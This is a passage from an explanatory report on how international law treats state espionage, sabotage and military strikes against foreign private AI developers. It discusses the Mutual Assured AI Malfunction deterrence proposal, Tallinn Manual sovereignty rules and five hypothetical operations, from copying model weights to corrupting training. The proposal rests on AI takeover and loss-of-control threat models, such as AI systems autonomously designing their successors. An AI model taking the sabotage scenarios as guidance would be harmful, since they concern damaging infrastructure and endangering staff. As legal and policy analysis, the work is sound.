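# International law on state operations against foreign private AI developers

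## Where the rules come from, and five test cases

International law on state operations against foreign private AI developers governs when one state may break into, sabotage or physically attack an artificial intelligence company or data centre in another state. No treaty addresses the subject specifically, so governments and their lawyers apply general rules on sovereignty, intervention in another state's affairs and the use of force, together with the grounds on which a state may justify or excuse a breach of them. Most of these rules are older than computer networks. UN member states have added voluntary norms for cyberspace, one of which concerns critical infrastructure, the facilities and services that a state has designated as vital to its society. It is unsettled whether AI developers count as critical infrastructure, and whether treating them as such would forbid sabotage meant to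 stop a dangerous AI project.

In this report, the acting state is the state that carries out or directs an operation. The host state is the state whose territory contains the targeted company or data centre. A developer is a private company that trains or serves advanced AI models. Sabotage is an operation intended to damage, disable or degrade a target, so copying information does not count.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

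Much of the current interest in the question comes from a deterrence proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The paper argues that states will threaten to sabotage rival AI projects rather than let a competitor be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

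Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may acquire weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrent, leaving those rivals to survive at its discretion. If the state loses control, they argue, every other state is in danger too. A rival that foresees either outcome therefore has a motive to act early. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The means they describe escalate from espionage, which shows a state how far a rival project has got, to covert cyber operations that degrade training runs, and then to physical attacks on data centres. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and their recommendations are mostly about keeping it stable. They say states should make clear in advance how they would escalate, build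 AI infrastructure far from population centres, and allow some transparency into data centres.

MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and Khoja explained in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state disrupts a rival's project before the project has harmed anyone. They liken this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously and design their own successors. Acting before any harm has occurred is legally awkward, because self-defence and countermeasures ordinarily respond to something that another state has already done.

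Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called the proposal's threatened sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that it would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also say that critics who call the threat coercive mistake self-defence for aggression, because a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and threatening sabotage can be a proportionate reply. Their essay uses these legal terms but cites no rule of international law to support them. Instead, they expect norms to shift towards accepting such operations once governments grasp the stakes.

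Most of the projects at issue belong to private companies. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way, funded by many of the world's most powerful corporations. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily. Physical attacks are no longer hypothetical either. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. The kind of operation MAIM envisages would therefore usually target a company, quite possibly in peacetime, in a state whose government may have little to do with the project.

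### Who holds the claim

Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), define international law as binding rules and principles that guide relations between sovereign states. A private company is not a party to those relations. In a common position on cyberspace, the African Union (2024) addresses two of the main rules, the duty to respect another state's territorial sovereignty and the prohibition on intervening in its affairs. Both apply between states, and only conduct attributable to a state can breach them. Lawyers use the term "internationally wrongful act" for conduct attributable to a state that violates one of its international obligations.

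Suppose the acting state's intelligence service disables a developer's computers. The developer loses revenue and perhaps equipment, but the right the operation may have infringed belongs to the host state. A criminal gang that did the same damage on its own behalf would commit a crime under domestic law but would not breach either rule. The African Union also holds that a state has a duty to protect the people and companies on its territory against unlawful cyber operations by foreign states or private groups.

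The developer's own loss can become a claim between states through diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up the claim of one of its nationals, a person or a company, against another state whose wrongful act injured that national. Formally, the state asserts its own right, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in *Mavrommatis* in 1924. A company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it was founded. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied that principle in *Barcelona Traction* in 1970, when it refused to let Belgium claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The Court also left each state free to decide whether to bring such a claim, how far to press it and when to drop it.

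A developer therefore depends on its government, which may stay silent because it runs similar operations itself or does not want to reveal how it traced the intruder. If the government does want to sue, it needs a court with jurisdiction, and the ICJ can hear disputes only between states that have consented. The company has few ways to bring a claim itself. Foreign states are generally immune from suit in national courts. Investment treaties let companies bring claims against states directly, but they normally cover only investments in the state being sued, so they do not help a developer whose data centre was in its own country.

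Two states can have a claim when a developer has the nationality of one and runs its data centre in the other. The host state can bring a claim over what happened on its territory, and the developer's home state can bring one for the company's loss.

### The sources and their weight

Article 38 of the ICJ's Statute gives the standard list of sources of international law. Treaties, custom and general principles of law bind states. Judicial decisions and scholarly writings are subsidiary sources that help a court determine what the binding rules are. National positions and the UN's voluntary norms also matter in cyberspace, though neither is on the list. National positions are evidence of what states take the law to be, and the voluntary norms create no legal obligation.

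The UN Charter of 1945 is a treaty that binds all 193 member states, and Article 103 gives it priority over their other treaties. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Gronke and Steinbrecher report a standing consensus among states that the Charter applies to their conduct in cyberspace, although some, including Russia, China and Iran, say existing law leaves gaps that only a new treaty can fill.

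Custom binds states without a treaty. It requires a general practice among states and *opinio juris*, their acceptance of that practice as law. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recalls that Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, expected these two elements to determine when a cyber operation violates another state's sovereignty. Schmitt, in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, observed that states classify most of their cyber practice and had published few statements of *opinio juris*, which made custom specific to cyberspace hard to identify. Lawyers therefore often ask whether older custom extends to cyber activities, which is the main question in *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*.

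Hendrycks and Khoja predict that norms will come to accept sabotage. In legal terms, this is largely a prediction about customary law. For custom to permit such operations, a good number of states would have to carry them out and openly defend them as lawful. Covert sabotage that a government denies is poor evidence of a right to commit it. The obstacle is greater for operations that amount to force. The African Union classes the prohibition of force as *jus cogens*, one of the small set of rules that states cannot set aside by agreement among themselves.

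Judgments of the ICJ bind only the parties to the case, but states and scholars treat them as the most authoritative readings of custom. Two of them come up in nearly every discussion of cyber operations, though neither involved computers. *Corfu Channel* (1949) arose from mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, and *Nicaragua* (1986) from American support for rebels in that country. An opinion article in The National, an Emirati newspaper, derives four levels of increasing gravity from the *Nicaragua* judgment: violation of sovereignty, unlawful intervention, use of force and armed attack. Only an armed attack gives rise to the right of self-defence.

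The Tallinn Manual counts as scholarly writing, though government lawyers consult it more than most. In 2009, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution in Estonia, invited experts to work out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Their manual appeared in 2013, and a second edition in 2017 added the peacetime rules, which matter most for covert operations against a company. The CCDCOE credits the second edition to nineteen international law experts and stresses that it represents only their views, not those of NATO or any state.

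According to Schmitt, who directed the project, a rule went into the Manual only if every expert agreed that it reflected the law as it stood, and the commentary beneath each rule records where they disagreed. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations commented unofficially on drafts at meetings in The Hague, but they had no vote. A rule in the Manual binds states only so far as it correctly states customary international law. The experts finalised the text in June 2016, before most governments had published anything on the subject, so later statements by states can outweigh it.

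The 2017 text is still the current edition, but a third is in preparation. In 2021 the CCDCOE launched a five-year project to revise the text in light of state practice and official statements. Like the current text, the new edition will not be binding. Schmitt is the project's director and co-general editor, according to the University of Reading. The five years are now over, and the CCDCOE does not appear to have announced a publication date. Just Security's undated profile of the other general editor, Marko Milanovic, lists the project as "ongoing".

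National positions are official statements, usually from a foreign ministry, of how a state understands international law in cyberspace. They can help show *opinio juris* and interpret treaties, but their precise weight remains uncertain. Kubo Mačák, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues that they contain legal reasoning and so differ from purely political declarations. Scottish Legal News reported in *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* in October 2026 that he wants governments to state what legal significance they intend. Talita Dias, who co-wrote a handbook for governments on drafting these documents, says in the University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions on cyber* that the vast majority come from the Global North.

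Counts of states with national positions differ widely. UNIDIR counted 37 in October 2026, in Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, while the article in The National gives a figure of more than 100. The article does not explain its figure, but it probably includes states covered by joint statements. The African Union's common position represents 55 member states, and a European Union declaration of November 2024 represents another 27, for a total of 82. If at least 19 of the 37 states with their own positions belong to neither body, the total passes 100. Joint statements also raise the count within NATO. By early 2026, 17 of its 32 members had issued their own positions and ten more counted only through the EU declaration, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*.

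The lower figure is the better guide to how many governments have worked out a detailed view of their own. A joint statement can also leave out relevant questions. The African Union's 55 members have taken a collective position on sovereignty and force, but the Union expressly reserves its position on the legality of countermeasures and the limits of necessity. Countermeasures and necessity are two of the defences that a state would be most likely to raise after sabotaging an AI project.

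The voluntary norms are political commitments. UN members have endorsed eleven of them, according to CADE's *OEWG Chair releases Zero Draft and Rev 1 of the Final Report*. They remain on the agenda of a permanent UN forum that held its first substantive meeting in July 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. A state that ignores a norm invites criticism, but it commits an internationally wrongful act only if the same conduct also breaches a binding rule.

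### Five test cases

The five test cases share the same facts and differ only in the operation, so that the rules can be compared. A developer with the nationality of the host state runs a single site there with 100,000 AI chips. The site trains the developer's next model and serves the current one to 50 million users. The acting state fears either that the host state might use the new model to dominate others or that nobody may be able to control it, and it carries out one of five operations.

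1. It copies the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The originals stay where they are and nothing stops working, but the acting state can now study the model or run it.
2. It covertly corrupts the training, so that the model comes out weaker than it should. The machines run as usual, and the developer may well blame its own methods for the poor result.
3. It disables the whole cluster for 30 days. No hardware breaks, and the developer cures the fault by reinstalling software. Until then training stops and the 50 million users have no service.
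4. It causes equipment at the site to fail, which destroys 20,000 chips. Nobody is hurt, and the other 80,000 chips survive.
5. It hits the site with a missile and kills members of staff.

The other facts are the same in all five cases. The two states are not at war when the operation begins. The acting state's own agencies carry it out, and the host state can prove this, so attribution is not at issue. The host state has not consented to the operation, and the UN Security Council has not authorised it. The host state's government neither owns the developer nor directs its research.

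Case 1 is espionage, and the other four are sabotage. Case 3 is a clear example of loss of functionality, where a system stops working as intended without physical damage. Case 2 is harder to classify because the cluster keeps computing while its product is spoiled.

More physical damage does not always mean more economic loss in these cases. In case 3, the developer loses 3 million chip-days of computing (100,000 chips shut down for 30 days). In case 4, it loses 20,000 chip-days each day, so the loss would take 150 days to reach the same total if the chips were not replaced. Case 4 is the graver of the two under a legal test based on broken hardware, but case 3 may well rank first under one based on disruption.

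## When an intrusion into a company violates its host state's sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory and what lies on it. Lawyers usually cite the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, in which Max Huber defined sovereignty as independence, meaning that a state may exercise the functions of a state within its own territory and exclude all other states from doing so. This authority covers a data centre just as it covers a factory or a farm. The EU's members affirmed in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) that states have jurisdiction over the computing infrastructure on their territory.

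Governments disagree about whether violating another state's sovereignty is in itself an internationally wrongful act. Most of those with a published position hold that it is. The United Kingdom holds that an operation is unlawful only if it also breaks a more specific rule, such as the prohibition on coercive intervention or on the use of force. Schmitt and Vihul (2017), in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, observed that the vast majority of hostile cyber operations by states raise only the question of sovereignty. Whether much of what a state might do to a developer is unlawful therefore depends on which view is correct.

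### Sovereignty as a rule or a principle

The British view dates from May 2018, when Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, gave the speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*. Wright (2018) called sovereignty fundamental to the international system but was "not persuaded" that it prohibits any cyber activity beyond what the rule against intervention already prohibits. Later governments kept this position. According to CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2022)*, Britain argues that any prohibition on states must be clearly established in international law, and that the general concept of sovereignty is not a sufficient basis for one.

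American support for this view is partial. Under President Obama, State Department lawyers considered violations of sovereignty unlawful. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's general counsel, moved closer to Britain's position in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*. He saw too little consistent state practice to conclude that customary international law generally prohibits cyber operations on another state's territory that fall short of intervention and force. In the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), the United States took a middle position. It wrote that such operations could violate international law "in certain circumstances", which it did not specify, but that remote operations on foreign computers are not unlawful as such.

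Gary Corn, a lawyer at US Cyber Command, and Robert Taylor, a former Pentagon lawyer, argued for the principle-only view in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), a year before Wright's speech. They start from the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, which they read to mean that a state may do whatever neither treaty nor custom forbids. They find no uniform ban on entering another state's domain. Foreign aircraft need permission to enter national airspace, many foreign ships may pass through territorial waters without it, and satellites may cross above any country. In their view, states would have to develop a rule for cyberspace too, and have not done so. They also discount the ICJ judgments that found violations of sovereignty, because those cases involved a substantial military presence or control of territory.

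Schmitt and Vihul replied that the rules on aircraft, ships and foreign police all rest on sovereignty itself. They also pointed to judgments in which the ICJ found only a violation of sovereignty. One of these, *Corfu Channel*, is especially awkward for Britain. The Royal Navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission after mines damaged British warships, and the Court held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. In 2015 the Court held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty by digging channels and stationing troops on Costa Rican territory, and it declined to decide whether Nicaragua had also used force.

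State practice is harder to interpret. Ney argued that many governments' silence about publicly known intrusions into foreign networks suggests that they see no general prohibition. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, cites research finding that no state accused of violating another's sovereignty has claimed a right to do so, which points the other way. Silence is weak evidence for either side because governments have other reasons to keep quiet.

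Governments' published positions clearly favour treating sovereignty as a rule. The EU's members declared that violating sovereignty is wrongful even without intervention or force, and the African Union called respect for territorial sovereignty a "primary rule". Those two bodies alone represent 82 states. Canada, which belongs to neither, has explicitly rejected the British view. Terry notes that Britain had to add a reservation when NATO reaffirmed the rule in its 2020 doctrine for cyber operations. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu surveyed the published positions of NATO's members for the CCDCOE in 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery, they found that most members treat sovereignty as a rule, while Britain opposes this view and the United States gives it some support.

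An international court would probably side with the majority. Customary law binds even states that reject it, with a narrow exception for those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. If the rule dates back to *Corfu Channel*, Britain objected too late to qualify for that exception.

The principle-only view leaves a state free to act as long as it stays below coercion and force. Corn and Taylor wanted that freedom for operations against the Islamic State group, which kept its online material on servers in many countries. But the view also limits how a state can respond when it is the victim. Wright accepted that a state may take countermeasures only in response to a prior wrongful act, so a host state that shared his view could answer non-coercive sabotage of a developer with protests or sanctions, but not with countermeasures. Schmitt and Vihul also warned that other states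 would claim the same freedom under their own, broader definitions of terrorism. States could define "dangerous AI project" at least as broadly.

### How Tallinn Rule 4 works

Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition prohibits cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The Manual recognises two grounds for finding a violation: the operation infringes the host state's territorial integrity, or it interferes with or usurps that state's inherently governmental functions.

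On territorial integrity, the experts began with physical consequences, the gravest effects. Most older violations of sovereignty were physical acts on another state's territory, so the experts reasoned by analogy that a remote operation with physical consequences there is a violation too. They then agreed that causing a loss of functionality is a violation if the victim has to make physical repairs to get its systems working again, for example by replacing hard drives. Schmitt and Vihul give the example of a server park, which no longer does its job whether an attacker destroys it or permanently disables its systems from a distance.

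The experts disagreed about less severe losses of functionality and reached no consensus on operations that cause none. According to the Manual's commentary, some would have treated an operation as a violation of sovereignty if it made programs run differently, altered or deleted data, or caused a temporary but significant outage.

Several governments have since gone further than the experts could agree to go as a group. In the United Nations compendium, Germany wrote that substantial impairments confined to software may violate sovereignty, depending on the circumstances. It considers a violation highly probable if such an impairment leads to substantive physical effects elsewhere in the country. The Czech Republic counts disruption of infrastructure as a violation if the disruption has a significant impact on national security, the economy, public health or the environment, according to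 the CCDCOE's collection of national positions. In a position on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, one government considers functionality lost when an operating system or database stops working as intended, as happens with ransomware.

Interference with a state's governmental functions violates its sovereignty even if it causes no damage. The Manual's examples of these functions include the delivery of social services, elections, tax collection, diplomacy and national defence. An operation that stopped a tax authority from collecting taxes would be a violation even if it damaged no computers. The EU's declaration adopts both grounds, though interference has less precedent in judgments and state practice.

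Private ownership is irrelevant to territorial integrity, which protects the host state's territory and everything on it, including a privately owned server. Germany adds that an operation may violate sovereignty even if the company it affects is neither critical infrastructure nor of special public interest. In Germany's view, an effect on critical infrastructure may indicate a violation but cannot establish one by itself, partly because states have no uniform definition of the term. Designating AI developers as critical infrastructure would therefore strengthen a host state's claim under the German approach, but the state would still have to show what the operation did.

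Under the second ground, ownership matters at least indirectly, because training a commercial model is not a governmental function and sabotaging the training therefore does not interfere with one. The second ground can still apply if the government depends on the developer. The Czech position covers interference with any data or services that are essential to governmental functions, if the interference significantly disrupts those functions. Suppose the host state's benefits agency used the developer's model to process claims, and payments stopped when the model went offline. The host state could then invoke the second ground even though a company owned the servers.

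### Whether entry alone is enough

Under Rule 4, whether an operation violates sovereignty depends on its effects. A stricter reading is that a state violates another state's sovereignty as soon as it enters a computer system there without permission. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this "pure" sovereignty, in contrast to "relative" sovereignty, under which the operation must also cause some harm.

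The African Union considers it unlawful for a state to access infrastructure on another state's territory without authorisation. It rejects any *de minimis* threshold, below which harm would be too slight to count as a violation, partly because states differ enormously in technical ability and a rule that allowed harmless intrusions would mostly benefit the strongest. France regards any unauthorised penetration of its systems by a state as a breach of sovereignty, according to the CCDCOE's *Scenario 23*. Iran has argued that unlawful intrusion into public or private systems may also be a breach. Brazil holds that merely intercepting telecommunications violates sovereignty, according to the CCDCOE.

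The pure view fits the older law on physical territory well. A foreign aircraft violates sovereignty by flying over a country without permission, even if it touches nothing. Terry cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. American officials called its presence a clear violation of sovereignty and international law, although they alleged no damage.

Most NATO members nevertheless apply some threshold. Kasper and Veersalu found that most would probably treat substantial harmful effects, such as physical damage, injury or death, as a breach, and that negligible effects would not be one. Between those extremes, allies look at the scope, scale, impact and severity of each operation. The United States defends a threshold partly by arguing that the internet's design may lead to some encroachment on other jurisdictions anyway. That argument explains why traffic may cross a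 foreign network without a breach, but it is a weaker defence of deliberately breaking into a particular company.

The EU's declaration mentions infringement of territorial integrity without saying how much harm that requires, so France and Germany could both subscribe to it. Kasper and Veersalu caution that the positions vary in detail and that a government's silence on a point does not mean it agrees. Neither view has enough support to be called settled custom. More states support the pure view, mainly because the African Union speaks for 55, but the threshold view has more support among the governments that have explained in detail which effects count.

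### Copying model weights

The threshold matters most for espionage, which is designed to leave the target working. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual takes the prevailing view that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might do so. Ney gave the usual reasons, which are that no treaty prohibits espionage and that states practise it constantly. A majority of the Manual's experts added that an espionage purpose does not make an otherwise unlawful operation lawful, but a minority thought espionage creates an exception for some operations.

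The closest worked example is the vaccine research scenario in the Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database of national positions and hypothetical cases. During a pandemic, a state's intelligence service copies eight months of research and trial data from a state-run hospital in a neighbouring country. It also makes the hospital's website unavailable for two days, so the public cannot arrange tests or see results. The CCDCOE's analysis treats the outage as a violation of sovereignty because it helped the virus spread and hampered the government's management of the crisis. The copying probably does not violate sovereignty, since the hospital kept its data and could continue its research, but that might change if the intrusion breached the trial's protocols and forced the trial to restart.

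Most of that reasoning also applies to stolen model weights. The developer keeps the originals, its cluster still runs and the host state still governs as before. The acting state gains more than it would from most stolen secrets, because it obtains a finished product it can run. But the harm is mainly a lost lead over competitors, and the threshold tests for sovereignty concern effects on territory or government. The qualification about the restarted trial may also apply. If the developer had to halt training for weeks to remove the intruder, the host state could argue that the theft had caused a serious loss of functionality. The acting state would reply that the developer had chosen to stop.

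Terry rejects the prevailing view and argues that a state that copies data from a server abroad is acting on the territory where the server stands, even if its agents never leave home. He also considers the act governmental, since the host state's own authorities would often need a court order to obtain the same data. He concludes that the acting state is exercising its power on foreign soil without permission, which the *Lotus* judgment forbids unless some rule allows it. Corn and Taylor rely on the same judgment for the opposite conclusion. *Lotus* contains both a presumption that states are free to act and a prohibition on exercising power in another state's territory, so the result depends on whether remote copying counts as acting there.

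Terry's best evidence of state support is the African Union's position, whose wording covers copying as well as damage. He also counts China and Russia as supporters because both objected to a provision in the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime that lets a state access some data abroad without the host state's consent. Their objection is weak evidence that two governments with very large espionage programmes consider such espionage unlawful. States generally say little about peacetime cyber espionage. The Toolkit lists only two statements on it, compared with 37 that address sovereignty.

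Governments have been more willing to condemn theft for commercial gain. In September 2015, the United States and China agreed that neither would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a competitive advantage. The G20 adopted similar language that year and expressly included trade secrets. These are political commitments, and according to the CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that they have not become customary international law. The UN's 2015 report on state behaviour in cyberspace did not include commercial espionage.

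Both commitments depend on intent. An intelligence service that copied weights to find out how close a rival was to a dangerous capability would not breach them, but it would if it passed the weights to a domestic AI company to help it catch up. Outsiders would struggle to tell why the weights were copied, particularly in a country whose government and leading developers work closely together. The service could also copy weights for security reasons and give them to a company later.

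### The Sony Pictures hack

The best-known destructive operation against a private company in peacetime is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures Entertainment, a film studio in California. It destroyed about three-quarters of the computers and servers in the studio's main operations. The United States publicly blamed North Korea, which had objected to a Sony comedy about assassinating its leader.

President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism" and said it was not an act of war. In January 2015 his government imposed sanctions on ten North Koreans. American officials strongly condemned the attack, but they do not appear to have said publicly that it violated American sovereignty or amounted to a use of force. They did not need to say so to impose sanctions, which are generally acts of retorsion, unfriendly but lawful measures that a state may take even if the other state has not broken the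 law. If the United States had responded with an otherwise unlawful operation, it would have needed to identify the rule that North Korea had broken.

Schmitt and Vihul took the view that the attack on Sony violated American sovereignty by infringing territorial integrity, provided that it was attributable to a state. They considered it less of a national security concern than interference with elections or tax collection would have been, but this did not change their legal conclusion. Their reasoning did not rely on Sony's ownership or line of business, so it would apply equally to the destruction of an AI developer's servers. The incident is much weaker as evidence of *opinio juris*, because the United States chose not to give its own legal classification.

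### Data centres that belong to a foreign company

Developers often run their models abroad. Suppose a company from state A operates a data centre in state B, and state C disables it. If C violated any state's sovereignty, it was primarily B's. A normally has no claim against C beyond diplomatic protection, because the data centre is not part of A's territory.

The same principle constrains A. If A's government decided that its own company's project was dangerous, it could order the company to stop under domestic law, but it could not send agents to B to switch off the machines without B's permission. The African Union holds that a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory, even if it is responding to unlawful cyber activities there and its actions cause no harm.

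If B agreed to let C disable the data centre, however, C would not violate B's sovereignty. The EU lists consent among the circumstances that excuse otherwise wrongful conduct. B would have no claim for what it had allowed, however strongly A and the company objected. A would need another basis for a claim, such as an investment treaty with B. A developer that builds abroad therefore relies on the host state to withhold consent as well as to protest afterwards.

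A could have its own sovereignty claim if the operation caused effects on its territory. According to the African Union, an operation against infrastructure in one state that causes a loss or impairment of functionality in a third state may also violate the third state's sovereignty. If hospitals in A lost systems that ran on the data centre in B, A would have a fairly strong argument. Its argument would be weaker if residents merely lost access to a chatbot, since the only thing to fail on A's territory would be a connection to a service abroad. The argument does not depend on the company's nationality, so any country whose systems failed could make it, including countries with no connection to the developer.

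Location also matters when a developer keeps copies of its weights in several countries. If the acting state takes a copy held in an African Union member state, the intrusion is unlawful under that member state's published position. The British government, however, has said that it recognises no separate rule of sovereignty, so it would have none to invoke if an identical copy were taken in Britain.

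### Cases 1 to 4

On the British view, none of the first four test cases violates sovereignty as such, so the host state would have to show intervention or force. The table below shows how the other positions differ. The German column is an inference from Germany's general criteria, which do not mention AI.

| Case | Tallinn Manual experts | Germany | African Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights copied | No violation | Probably no violation | Violation |
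| 2. Training corrupted | No consensus | Possible violation | Violation |
| 3. Cluster disabled for 30 days | No consensus | Probable violation | Violation |
| 4. 20,000 chips destroyed | Violation | Violation | Violation |

If sovereignty is a rule, Case 4 is clearly a violation, because the operation destroys property on the host state's territory and the developer has to replace hardware. The fact that the other 80,000 chips survived might affect how grave the violation is, but not whether there is one. Whether Case 1 is a violation depends almost entirely on the choice between the pure view and a threshold.

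In case 3 the developer repairs everything with software, so the operation falls just outside the cases on which the Tallinn experts agreed. Later national positions favour the host state. A month without service for 50 million users is hard to call negligible, and a system that will not run until its owner reinstalls the software resembles the ransomware example on the Cyber Policy Portal. The Czech test requires a significant impact on the economy or another national interest, and whether case 3 meets it would depend on how heavily businesses relied on the model. The vaccine scenario involved a much shorter outage, but it harmed public health and disrupted a government response, and neither happens in case 3. Most states that accept a threshold would probably still find a violation, though none has published a minimum number of days or users.

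Case 2 is the hardest because the answer depends on how one describes the damage. The acting state can say that the cluster lost no functionality, since every chip kept computing, no component needed repair and the developer's customers noticed nothing. The host state can say that the system was meant to train a capable model and failed to do so. Both descriptions are accurate, and Rule 4 does not specify which to use. Some of the Manual's experts would have found a violation where an operation makes programs run differently or alters data, but they did not persuade the rest.

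The size of the loss supports the host state's claim. If the developer has to discard 30 days of training, it loses the same amount of computing as in case 3. It would be odd for the law to protect a developer whose machines stand idle for a month but not one whose machines spend it on useless work. Germany's approach can accommodate this argument because it requires a substantial functional impairment, not a visible outage. But the harm in case 2 stays within one company, whereas case 3 also deprives the public of a service. States that weigh the scope and impact of an operation might treat that difference as decisive.

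If the developer unknowingly releases the corrupted model and it later causes physical damage in a factory or hospital, the host state could also rely on that damage to support its claim. It would have to show that the corruption, rather than an ordinary defect in the model, caused the damage. Without such damage, the host state's claim in case 2 is defensible but untested. No government appears to have said publicly whether covertly corrupting a company's training run violates sovereignty.

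## Whether sabotage of a private developer is a prohibited intervention

The rule of non-intervention prohibits a state from coercing another state in matters that the other state may decide for itself. No government disputes that the rule is binding, so a host state could invoke it even against Britain, which recognises no separate rule of sovereignty. But an intervention is usually harder to prove than a violation of sovereignty. The host state must show that the operation coerced the state itself, but in all five test cases the acting state attacks a company.

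Lawyers usually take the rule against intervention from paragraph 205 of the ICJ's *Nicaragua* judgment. The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court held that a prohibited intervention must concern matters that sovereignty leaves each state to "decide freely", such as its political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Lawyers call these matters the state's *domaine réservé*, or reserved domain. Interference with them is unlawful if it is coercive. Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition applies the same two elements, reserved domain and coercion, to cyber operations.

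The Court called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define it, though its findings on the facts give some guidance. It held that financing the contras was an intervention but not a use of force, and that arming and training them was both. Nicaragua had also complained that the United States suspended aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. The Court declined to treat this economic pressure as a breach and gave almost no reasons. Sabotaging a developer falls between these examples. It is more intrusive than an embargo, but the loss of a training run at a country's leading AI company does not challenge the government's authority as armed rebels do.

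### Whether AI research is a matter for the state

The argument for placing AI development in the reserved domain is that international law leaves each state free to subsidise the training of advanced models, license it, ban it or leave it alone. Marko Milanovic, the Tallinn Manual editor, argued in 2023 that a matter belongs to the reserved domain if international law leaves the state any discretion over it. He included the choice of a 5G network supplier and, arguably, the development of a microchip industry. By the same reasoning, national AI policy would qualify, even if the policy is to let companies do as they like.

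Governments increasingly describe AI as a sovereign concern. An index by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, listed nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026, all aimed at building AI capabilities free from foreign control (cited in Kurosaki, 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*). Britain describes computing infrastructure as a critical strategic asset in its AI action plan.

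The opposing argument is that a company's project is distinct from national policy. If a training run fails, the host state's laws, licences and subsidies do not change. A state's freedom to choose its economic system also cannot protect everything that happens within it. Otherwise, foreign agents who burned down a bakery would be intervening in the host state's choice of a market economy. Even Milanovic holds that pressure on companies falls outside the rule against intervention, unless a state uses it to coerce their government indirectly.

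Some governments also describe the protected matters more narrowly than he does. In the United Nations compendium, Australia refers to a state's ability to control or govern matters of "an inherently sovereign nature". New Zealand uses similar language. Governments usually give elections, parliaments, financial systems and public health as examples. Training a commercial model has little in common with these.

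The two arguments are compatible if the host state can show that the acting state attacked the company to defeat the government's policy. The strength of that claim depends on the acting state's motive. If the acting state fears that the host state will use the new model to dominate others, its target is the host state's future power, which is closely connected to defence and foreign policy. If it fears that nobody will be able to control the model, it may be indifferent to the host state's policies and want only to stop one experiment. The host state's claim is then weaker, although the acting state is still overriding the host state's decision to permit the experiment.

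State involvement in the project would strengthen the claim. If the government had paid for some of the chips under a national AI plan, sabotage would damage something the government itself had decided to build. The effect of a government contract would depend on what it covered. A licence for office software would add little, while a contract to supply the defence ministry would connect the model to defence, one of the most clearly sovereign functions. If the government directed the research, it would be much harder to object that the target is merely a company. Kurosaki mentions a 2023 trial under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, in which they retrained AI models while their drones were in flight. Corrupting those models would have interfered directly with the work of three armed forces.

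Showing that an operation interferes in state affairs does not prove coercion. For example, an intelligence service that copies a defence ministry's model interferes in state affairs without forcing the state to do anything.

The reserved domain also excludes anything international law forbids, because a state cannot "decide freely" to do it. Milanovic argues, for example, that a cyber operation that stops an army from inciting genocide on social media would not be an intervention, however coercive, although it might still violate sovereignty. No treaty currently restricts the training of advanced AI. One that did would shrink the reserved domain in the same way, but only for the states that joined it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that states agree on a moratorium and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter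 by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. Such a country would keep its freedom to decide, because a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

### Two meanings of coercion

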